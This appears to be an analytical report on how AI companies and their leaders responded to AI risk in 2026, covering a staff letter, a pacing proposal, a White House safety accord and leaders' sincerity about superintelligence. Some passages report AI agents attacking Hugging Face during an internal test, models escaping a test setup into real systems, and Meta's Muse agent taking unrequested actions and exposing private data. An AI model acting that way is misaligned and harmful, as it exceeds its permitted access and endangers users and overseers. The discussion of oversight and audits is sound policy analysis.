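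The signatories' seniority matters more than their number. Google's included Anca Dragan, who leads its work on AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Shane Legg also signed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. Meta's included its chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue. This was a change from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety pointed out that Meta's leaders were absent from its statement on extinction. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* also lists Microsoft among the signatories' employers, but not Amazon, Apple or Nvidia.

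The signatories did not necessarily agree on much beyond the request itself. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely hard and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. His colleague Laura Weidinger wrote that if AI will be "as transformational as electricity", people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. Jassy uses the same comparison to argue that Amazon should invest quickly.

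OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. The same day, Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, published his view that talk of AI doom and centralised control was the greater danger, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026, in Chinese). He and Meta's chief scientist for AI thus took nearly opposite positions within hours of each other.

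The signatories' comments were personal and do not bind their employers. The signatories also asked a government to act, which is easier than asking their own managers to cancel a training run. But a Meta employee who signs a letter that the company's founder dislikes takes some risk, and someone in Yue's job sees test results that the public does not. The letter is good evidence that many well-informed people inside these companies are worried, but very little evidence of what the companies will do.

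### Who agreed with Amodei?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the letter. He wrote that the industry must slow how fast it improves its models so that work on preventing risks can catch up. His reasons, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown on a small scale what a misaligned and more capable system might do. He thought such systems could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

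He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, examine how it trains its models and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

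Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Several heads of rival companies replied within days, mostly with approval. The table includes OpenAI's Sam Altman for comparison.

| Leader | Position on pacing | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Supported the proposal | No new commitment reported; he already wanted a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown |
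| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed "deliberate pacing" | No specific commitment reported |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | No policy named |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each lab should slow down for its own reasons, without a joint agreement | A promise to use "the significant majority" of computing power to serve people, with no figures |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed | A promise to admit evaluators with employee-like access |

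Musk's reply was the warmest and the least specific. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that it backed Amodei's argument without outlining a policy. Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Like Hassabis's plan for tests before release, Musk's suggestion does not cover models used only inside a lab. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

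Hassabis also backed the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His support is more believable than Musk's because he had called in July for an institution that could coordinate a slowdown. But by September he no longer ran the lab day to day, so he could not promise on his own that Google would admit evaluators. Nadella welcomed pacing but also called for many competing models, which would make a joint limit harder to agree on and police.

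Zuckerberg was the only one of these leaders to reject coordination openly. His position has the advantage of needing no treaty or regulator's permission, but it requires the public to trust each lab to judge its own speed. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that the whole industry would probably have to leave its default path.

Nobody from Amazon, Apple or Nvidia appears in accounts of the first reactions. The closest Amazon came was ten weeks later, when Matt Garman commented on halting the production of new models but made no promise about Amazon's own models.

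Antitrust law gives companies a legitimate reason to avoid joint promises. Competitors who agree to produce less may be breaking it, and Amodei conceded that some useful kinds of coordination would need the government's help. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. But antitrust concerns don't apply to embedded evaluators, because a company can invite them in without consulting its rivals, as Anthropic did. Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX could each have matched that step in a one-line reply, as Altman did for OpenAI.

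Commercial position does not explain the replies very well either. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and that it is preparing to go public. A leader might like a slowdown that preserves its lead. By that reasoning, the companies behind Anthropic should all have objected, yet Musk and Hassabis applauded and only Zuckerberg refused. Musk and Hassabis may have hoped to catch up while the leaders waited, or they may have expected nothing to happen. Trump soon rejected a slowdown, so nobody had to act on the second and third steps.

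### Meta's delay and Google's restricted launch

Meta says it delayed Muse, its personal agent, for months over safety and security concerns. The agent came out on 8 September and rose to the top of the American iPhone download chart, according to Pearl (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*. Meta therefore gave up months of use of a product that people evidently wanted to try. This is among the clearest sacrifices a large company made in response to risk in 2026. In mid-September, Zuckerberg cited the delay while suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

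In the last weeks before the launch, Meta's engineers found several weaknesses, at least one of which could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*. The problem reached Zuckerberg, and security staff worked nights and weekends to fix it. According to UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch*, which summarises Koebler's article, a source at Meta said that staff had to fix it without moving the launch date, and called the result hasty and insufficiently thought out. The source added that many leading engineers considered a major data breach inevitable.

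That is one person's view, and a scramble before a big launch is not unusual. Meta also offers outside researchers up to $300,000 for finding a weakness of this kind, which suggests it takes the danger seriously. The two accounts are compatible, since Meta may have waited for months while the product was plainly unready, then refused to wait a few more weeks once it had a launch date. In that case, the date would have been the deciding factor at the end, rather than the state of the agent.

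After the launch, Muse took actions that nobody had requested, and some employees worried that it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). Meta had also tested passing some tasks to a "human concierge", a contractor who made phone calls for the user. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's promise of an agent so private that even Meta could not see what people told it.

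These problems are faults in a new product with access to people's accounts, and none involves superintelligence. A company that thought AI was only a useful tool would have had the same reasons to fix them. The delay shows that Meta will postpone a launch over security, but it is weaker evidence about whether Meta would stop training a model it feared it could not control.

On 30 September, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, and limited access at first instead of delaying the launch. The model was already months late in August, so Google had a strong commercial reason to sell it widely at once. Starting with a small group lets a developer watch how people use a model and correct faults before millions have it. It also saves computing power, which Google has to divide between its own researchers and its customers. The restriction shows caution only to the extent that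 Google decided who got access, and when, on the basis of safety rather than capacity.

### What the six companies signed

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Amodei for Anthropic and its president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text fits on one page and commits each company to four layers of control:

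- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
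- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and sees that the company deals with the problems they find.

Despite the accord's title, the six companies had not agreed on how to handle AI far beyond human ability. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence", so the title refers to AI in general. We therefore can't tell from Pichai's signature whether he expects superintelligence in the sense that Hassabis or Suleyman would use. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

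The accord has no legal force. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The six companies already followed several of the practices, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

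The Gemini incidents are a good test of what the accord would change. Its first layer addresses this kind of break-in, and a competent internal team might have asked Irregular how it kept its tests offline, which could have prevented the problem. But if it had happened anyway, Google could have reported it to the auditor and the board committee, fixed the fault and never told the public. All four layers carry information upwards inside the company, but none requires it to publish anything.

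An auditor under the accord would also see less than Amodei's embedded evaluators. The auditor checks whether the controls are operating as intended. Suppose a company's only control on hacking tests is to record every outside connection. An auditor could confirm that the recording works, but an evaluator who sat with the engineers every week might ask why the test computers could connect to anything at all.

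Microsoft, Amazon and Apple are not among the six signatories, and accounts of the signing do not explain why. The accord was made on behalf of companies that train and deploy frontier models. That may explain Apple's absence, since it is renting its best model from Google, and could partly explain Amazon's, since an Amazon executive had admitted that the company's models were behind. It does not explain why Microsoft is absent, since Microsoft trains very large models and supplies OpenAI's to its customers, or why Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed. Absence from the accord does not prove carelessness. Microsoft has published a detailed Code of Conduct for its models, and its safety framework still contains the plainest promise to pause. But the accord's timetable does not apply to Microsoft, or to Amazon and Apple, which are two of the largest companies supplying AI to others.

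### The deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six companies and set some, according to a White House statement that CNA reports. Each company agreed to have these in place by 31 December 2026:

- an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models;
- an announced process for introducing controls on how its models behave, including controls that stop them from entering systems in unexpected ways.

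The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review whether they are complying.

The accord's dates make it easier to check than anything the leaders said in September. Google is due to hire an auditor by 31 December, for example, and a journalist can ask for the auditor's name. The other commitments are weaker, because a company that writes its own minimum standards can write easy ones, and a meeting that is only aimed for could be delayed. An auditor hired on 31 December would also have only one month before the committee met. That is too short to examine a frontier developer's controls properly, so the first review may establish little more than that the teams exist.

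The Irregular episode is also a warning about relying on auditors. Irregular was an outside specialist working for four leading labs, and one mistake in its setup let models from all four into real systems. Outside scrutiny helps only if the outsider is competent, and if every company hires the same firm, its errors affect them all. The auditor would also be working for the company it audits, much as the standards body Hassabis proposed would depend on the industry for funding.

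### Can the companies police themselves?

Karpf argued against self-regulation two weeks before the accord, in his reply to Amodei. He agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he argues that technologies develop in whatever direction earns money unless regulation changes the incentives, so the competing companies shouldn't set the pace. Even a company that wants to be careful has shareholders and may lose customers to a less careful rival.

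The history of such promises partly supports him. President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023. Three years later, models from four leading developers had broken into real systems and Google and Meta had weakened their wording on when they would stop, but nobody could fine the companies for either.

Amodei answers that companies should set standards voluntarily while legislators work, because laws take time and AI is moving quickly. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at the start-up Thinking Machines, similarly said in his comment on the staff letter that he wanted labs to begin designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. An international treaty would take even longer than legislation. An auditor who finds a badly isolated test computer in January 2027 does some good, even if the ideal law would not have required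 the inspection until 2029.

That is a strong argument for starting, but only if voluntary steps add to regulation. Amodei wrote of acting "in parallel" with the legislative route, and in November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for a law. Trump, however, presents the accord as a reason the government need not impose rules. Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the labs, and he can support it without accepting any limit on speed.

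Which of these views prevails will depend partly on people outside the companies. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would turn many of the accord's principles into law, including outside evaluation. California has created a process for approving AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits. If the six companies meet their deadlines, they will already be carrying out such duties. They will then have less reason to call the duties impractical, but they will also be able to tell legislators that the law is unnecessary.

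## Do company leaders believe what they say about superintelligence?

The promises the six companies made in September 2026 are more credible if their leaders believe their own warnings. An executive who expects dangerous superintelligence has a reason to slow down without being forced to, while one who mentions it only to raise money does not. Outsiders have to infer what leaders believe by comparing their public statements with their private writing and their requests to legislators. On that evidence, DeepMind's founders have probably meant what they said about AGI for many years. Leaders elsewhere seem to hold a mixture of beliefs and voice whichever suits the occasion.

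### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that leaders believe what they say. They see models and test results before anyone outside their companies, and some of them worked on AGI when most researchers thought it a waste of time. If they are sincere, they should tell staff, investors and legislators roughly the same thing, should have said it before they could profit from it, and should sometimes accept a loss because of it.

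Sceptics think leaders' talk of superintelligence is hype. Data centres cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and superintelligence is the largest payoff anyone can promise to justify them. Warnings about it also imply that governments should leave the technology to the few companies able to handle it. If the sceptics are right, leaders would talk about superintelligence most when they need money or face regulation, stop when it no longer benefits them, and write in private about customers and rivals instead.

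It is also possible that leaders partly believe what they say, and that incentives affect which beliefs they voice. An executive who gives superintelligence a 20% chance within ten years can mention it to recruits and leave it out of a letter to shareholders without being dishonest. Incentives also affect who becomes a leader. Somebody who thinks AGI is near is more likely to start a lab, and a company that is investing in language models is more likely to promote an executive who believes in them, as Meta did with Wang. If this is right, leaders' private messages would show disagreement but few outright lies, and companies would continue their projects even as they changed how they described them to suit the circumstances.

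A weakness of the selective belief explanation is that it can fit almost any evidence. But an email in which executives planned to exaggerate the danger would be evidence of hype rather than selective belief. If a leader kept giving the same warning for years while it cost the company money, that would be evidence of sincerity.

### The case for hype

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It bases this on executives' statements, press interviews and surveys of researchers. It argues that a goal so large and vague outranks every other goal. For example, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate by saying that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. In the institute's account, this becomes an argument for more data centres,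 because AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. Unlike promoters of AGI, people who promoted earlier technical fixes had to explain how the fixes would work.

The institute adds that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing to companies that already own the computers and data. It thinks warnings of extinction have the same effect, since they make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

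This is a good account of who benefits from talk of AGI, but it doesn't show that the speakers doubt what they say. A drug company profits when people fear a disease, but the disease may still be real. The institute also cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey is old for this field, and even if the majority was right, the leaders could have been sincere but mistaken.

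*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of how such promises last. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at no definite date, so nobody can check it now, whereas ordinary hype concerns a product due soon, which buyers can eventually test. The paper uses statements and documents from AGI leaders to identify nine kinds of uncertainty, each of which lets leaders revise a promise without breaking it. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what it is for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics.

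In this theory, much of the pressure comes from venture capital. A fund backs many start-ups and needs one enormous success. A 1% chance of $50 billion is worth $500 million on average, while a 50% chance of $400 million is worth $200 million. Founders therefore gain more by promising something vast and vague than something modest and precise.

The large companies pay for their data centres mainly with money from their existing businesses, so venture capital affects them only indirectly, through the AI labs they invest in and supply. The theory therefore explains OpenAI better than it explains Google.

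Belsunces Gonçalves chooses statements to illustrate a theory rather than to test it, and the chronology is not always reliable. The paper places the open letter calling for a pause six days after a Senate hearing in May 2023, although the letter came out that March. One of the paper's own examples also counts against the theory. In 2011 Shane Legg estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he was still naming 2028 more than a decade later, after Google had bought his company and chatbots had become a large business. His undemanding definition of "minimal AGI" makes the forecast easier to meet, but he has not pushed the date back even though it is now two years away, which is fairly strong evidence that he is sincere.

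### Do the leaders follow a script?

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays that appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2024: Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about 10,000. The method is critical discourse analysis, a close reading that asks what a text assumes, what it leaves out and whose authority it supports. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

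- The author disclaims the role of prophet, then prophesies. Amodei says he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets, and goes on to forecast the cure of most diseases and a doubled lifespan.
- AGI appears inevitable. Altman presents an "Intelligence Age" as the successor to the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
- The author admits the risks, but the admission changes nothing in the forecast.
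- The company seems indispensable to the future described, though the author barely mentions its commercial interests.

The two rivals have different attitudes to risk and had good reason to sound different, so the resemblance between their essays suggests that a leader in their position is drawn towards this kind of essay whatever he privately thinks. That fits selective belief well. Barkett does not conclude that either man is lying, and concedes that imitation and shared market pressures could explain part of the resemblance. Two essays are also a very small sample, and the analysis includes no company in a different position for comparison.

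Barkett limits the claim to frontier companies that emphasise safety, address policymakers and say that civilisation is at stake. He names Google DeepMind, Meta AI and xAI as cases for future study. Demis Hassabis's July 2026 essay seems to fit fairly well, except that his worry about risk leads to a practical proposal for an outside standards body. Suleyman rejects the race to AGI while announcing a superintelligence team, which resembles the disclaimer of prophecy. Zuckerberg fits poorly because he openly promotes Meta's plans and attacks its rivals' plans. Jassy writes to shareholders about returns, so he has no need to hide a commercial interest. Barkett's findings probably carry over to Google DeepMind and partly to Microsoft AI, but not to large technology companies in general.

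### Is fear a good sales pitch?

Hype explains companies' promises about superintelligence better than their warnings, because few businesses advertise a product by saying it might kill their customers. Public fear can also make it harder for companies to get permission to build. A poll reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) found that 79% of Americans thought AI safety mattered more than having frontier models, and 73% said they would oppose a data centre in their neighbourhood.

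Hassabis and Amodei warned more urgently about AI's dangers in 2026, even though such warnings had become unpopular, which is moderate evidence that they are sincere. The usual explanation for these warnings is that fear impresses investors, even if it worries voters. An article in The Verge from December 2025, republished by Digitpatrox, says that for a time companies got good publicity and large investments by claiming their technology was dangerously powerful, until the public turned against the idea. If leaders only wanted to impress investors, their warnings should have faded after that. However, the attack on Hugging Face had also made it harder for them to stay silent.

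Most of the large companies never used fear to sell AI. The chief executives of Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang complained that talk of doom put investors off. If frightening people were a reliable way to sell AI, companies this good at marketing would presumably have done it. The warnings come disproportionately from labs whose founders already held these views, and a general sales strategy would not easily explain that pattern.

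Some founders also held these views before they had anything to sell. Hassabis was giving talks about building AGI in 2010, and Musk has warned of disaster since 2014. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, that AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of computing, although it published that timeline during its legal dispute with Musk. A founder with no product needs investors badly, so early statements are not free of commercial motives. But in 2010 a promise of AGI was at least as likely to put investors off as to attract them.

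### How "AGI" went out of fashion

In 2025 several leaders stopped using the term "AGI", which had brought them a lot of attention. The table draws mainly on *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025).

| Leader or company | Earlier position | Position later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Confident in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI | AGI is "not a super-useful term" |
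| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Committed to "building full general intelligence" | "Personal superintelligence" |
| Microsoft | Its researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023 | "Humanist superintelligence" |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Predicted AGI within three to five years in April | Urged the industry to stop fixating on superhuman AI |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | Still AGI |

Goldman gives several reasons. The term was vague, and executives worried that it had raised expectations the technology could not meet. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. The AGI clause also made the term legally awkward for OpenAI and Microsoft. The Verge's article lists similar problems with definitions and contracts, and also cites public fear.

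None of these reasons explains the whole change. "AGI" had been vague for two decades, so vagueness doesn't explain the timing. Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs five weeks before GPT-5 was released, so GPT-5 cannot explain his choice of word. The contract affected only two companies, and Microsoft was already free of its ban on pursuing AGI when it announced its superintelligence team. Public fear should have led companies to choose a milder word.

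Zuckerberg and Suleyman chose a stronger term than AGI, and Suleyman places superintelligence far beyond it. A leader who privately thought progress was slowing would have little reason to promise more. The adjectives "personal" and "humanist" make more sense as a response to fear, since both suggest that the technology will serve the customer. They also let a company that is behind claim to be pursuing a different goal. The commentator M.G. Siegler describes "personal superintelligence" as a way for Zuckerberg to redefine success after Meta's Llama models had fallen short. When Microsoft followed with "humanist superintelligence", Fortune called it the latest company to "rebrand" its AI work in this way.

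Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that Altman had disowned the term "AGI" to avoid regulation. Tegmark thought companies were smarter to discuss AGI only in private with their investors. Outsiders rarely hear such conversations, so his claim is hard to check. It is also a weak general explanation, because the term "superintelligence" attracts regulators at least as much. In October 2025, campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence by name.

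The change in Altman's language between January and August is moderately strong evidence for selective belief over plain sincerity. His estimate of how near AGI was could hardly have changed as much in that time, and OpenAI kept building the same kind of models. Hassabis kept the same vocabulary, so he again looks more like a sincere believer.

### Why did "superintelligence" become official?

The American government adopted the word in September 2026 mainly because Donald Trump dislikes the word "artificial". He had said so at an AI summit in July 2025, where he called the technology "pure genius", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump wants to rename term ‘Artificial Intelligence’*. After announcing the new name to the United Nations General Assembly, he told reporters that "artificial" reminded him of fake news and that the technology was bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according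 to Hindustan Times' *‘Far bigger than internet’*.

The more formal reason in Trump's executive order is that federal language should reflect the technology's "transformative capabilities" and the "limitless opportunities" it creates. Tom's Hardware adds that Americans were increasingly opposed to data centres and that Trump saw this as a branding problem.

These reports do not mention any company asking for the change, though it suits companies. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist quoted in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, said that developers have every interest in such a name but that it is "just marketing". Musk used the term in front of Trump, but this is almost no evidence of what Musk believes, since few executives would correct a president who was hosting them for lunch.

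Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* points out that a government report on the risks of "super intelligence" might now be about today's chatbots or a system far beyond any human. The ambiguity also makes the term less useful as a warning. Opponents of Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed bill to ban superintelligence could now use the government's term to describe it as a ban on AI.

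### What Microsoft's executives wrote in private

Private messages are better evidence, and the largest published collection about AGI at one of these companies comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk alleged that OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission with Microsoft's help. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The table draws on GeekWire's review of more than 200 of the court documents, its live coverage of Nadella's testimony, and Khaleej Times' *Microsoft boss to testify on his role in OpenAI's founding* (2026).

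| Date | What Microsoft's leaders wrote | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. | Fairly strong evidence that they did not then expect AGI soon |
| June 2019 | Kevin Scott, the technology chief, was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google. Nadella forwarded this as the reason to invest in OpenAI. | Strong evidence of a commercial motive |
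| July 2019 | Amy Hood, the finance chief, doubted that OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was very altruistic, and expected most of the money to come from cloud computing. | Moderate evidence of a commercial motive |
| April 2022 | Nadella did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. | Moderate evidence that he expected a new computing platform, but not necessarily AGI |
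| January 2023 | A memo to the board projected a $92 billion return on $13 billion. | Almost nothing, because OpenAI capped investors' returns at the time |

When Microsoft and OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment of $1 billion in July 2019, Altman said that creating AGI would be the most important technological development in human history, and Nadella echoed him. A month earlier, Nadella's private reason for the deal had been Google's lead in AI. This counts against the view that Microsoft invested because it expected AGI. It does not show that Nadella was lying, since he could have believed AGI was important and still seen Google as the more urgent problem. Microsoft also agreed to a clause about AGI, which would have been odd if both sides had thought the idea was only publicity.

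Commercial concerns also dominated when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nadella and Scott gave Altman their views on possible new directors for OpenAI, whose stated purpose was safe AGI. Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Anyone would expect this from a large investor, so it is only weak evidence about what he thought of the danger of AGI.

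The emails that GeekWire quotes do not support the cynical version of the hype explanation, since no Microsoft executive in them proposes to exaggerate AGI or its dangers to raise money. The executives openly disagree with one another, and some doubt OpenAI's ideals, as selective belief predicts. In March 2018, Scott wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew of its plans to "build a closed, for-profit thing". Lawyers questioned him about that email at the trial, according to GeekWire.

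A 2018 email from Eric Horvitz, later Microsoft's chief scientific officer, is mild evidence that Musk's fear of AI was genuine. Horvitz suspected that OpenAI was training AI to beat people at video games because Musk wanted to show why everybody should worry about it. Horvitz was not trying to flatter Musk and had no audience to impress. Musk was also telling people that OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI was asking Microsoft for discounts worth hundreds of millions of dollars at the time (Sherwood News, 2026).

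Musk's lawyers chose many of these exhibits to show that money had corrupted a charity, so the record probably overstates commercial motives. This bias is less likely to affect Scott's email about Google, which first became public in a separate antitrust case. The messages are also old, and most of the doubts about AGI date from before GPT-3. Microsoft's leaders could easily have changed their minds as the models improved, and both Scott and Horvitz signed the statement on extinction in 2023. No comparable set of messages shows what the heads of Google, Meta or Amazon privately think about superintelligence.

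A more recent suit may produce evidence of what company leaders believe. Microsoft shareholders allege that its leaders praised its AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while the company was falling behind, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*. No court has tested the claim, and it concerns the quality of Microsoft's products rather than the company's views on superintelligence.

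### What did the companies ask legislators for?

A leader who fears catastrophe should want rules against it, including rules that bind their own company. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses and traced the recurring accounts of AI in what they said. Most of them represented the technology industry. They used their descriptions of AI to argue for some kinds of regulation and to dismiss others as unworkable or even un-American.

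At the hearing of 12 September 2023, for example, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licences for the most capable models, which a company of Microsoft's size could easily obtain. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told the same senators that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction, which suited a company that wanted to sell as many chips as possible. Both men may have been sincere, but selective belief explains such a close match between each company's account of the danger and its commercial interests better than sincerity alone. Testimony is only the public part of lobbying, so Leach's method cannot show what the companies asked for in private meetings.

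Positions on actual bills are more informative. California's SB 1047 aimed to prevent the kind of catastrophe that Hassabis and Legg, of Google DeepMind, had warned about in 2023. In 2024 Google and Meta objected to the bill, while Musk supported it. Google's objection is only modest evidence that its leaders don't believe their warnings, since a sincere believer can still oppose a badly written bill. Musk's support is moderate evidence that his fear is real, because the bill would have covered his own company, xAI.

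The campaign against state laws is harder to reconcile with public warnings. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. The proposal came without a federal safety law to replace state rules, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. That same month Zuckerberg told his staff that superintelligence was coming into sight, and Hassabis said, according to Belsunces Gonçalves, that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030, which would have been about halfway through the ban.

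Amazon rarely warned of catastrophe, so this position was consistent with its public statements. For Google, it is fairly strong evidence that the company did not act on what Hassabis, the head of its AI lab, said he expected. It is much weaker evidence about Hassabis's own beliefs, because he did not direct Google's lobbying and a year later proposed safety tests that could become compulsory.
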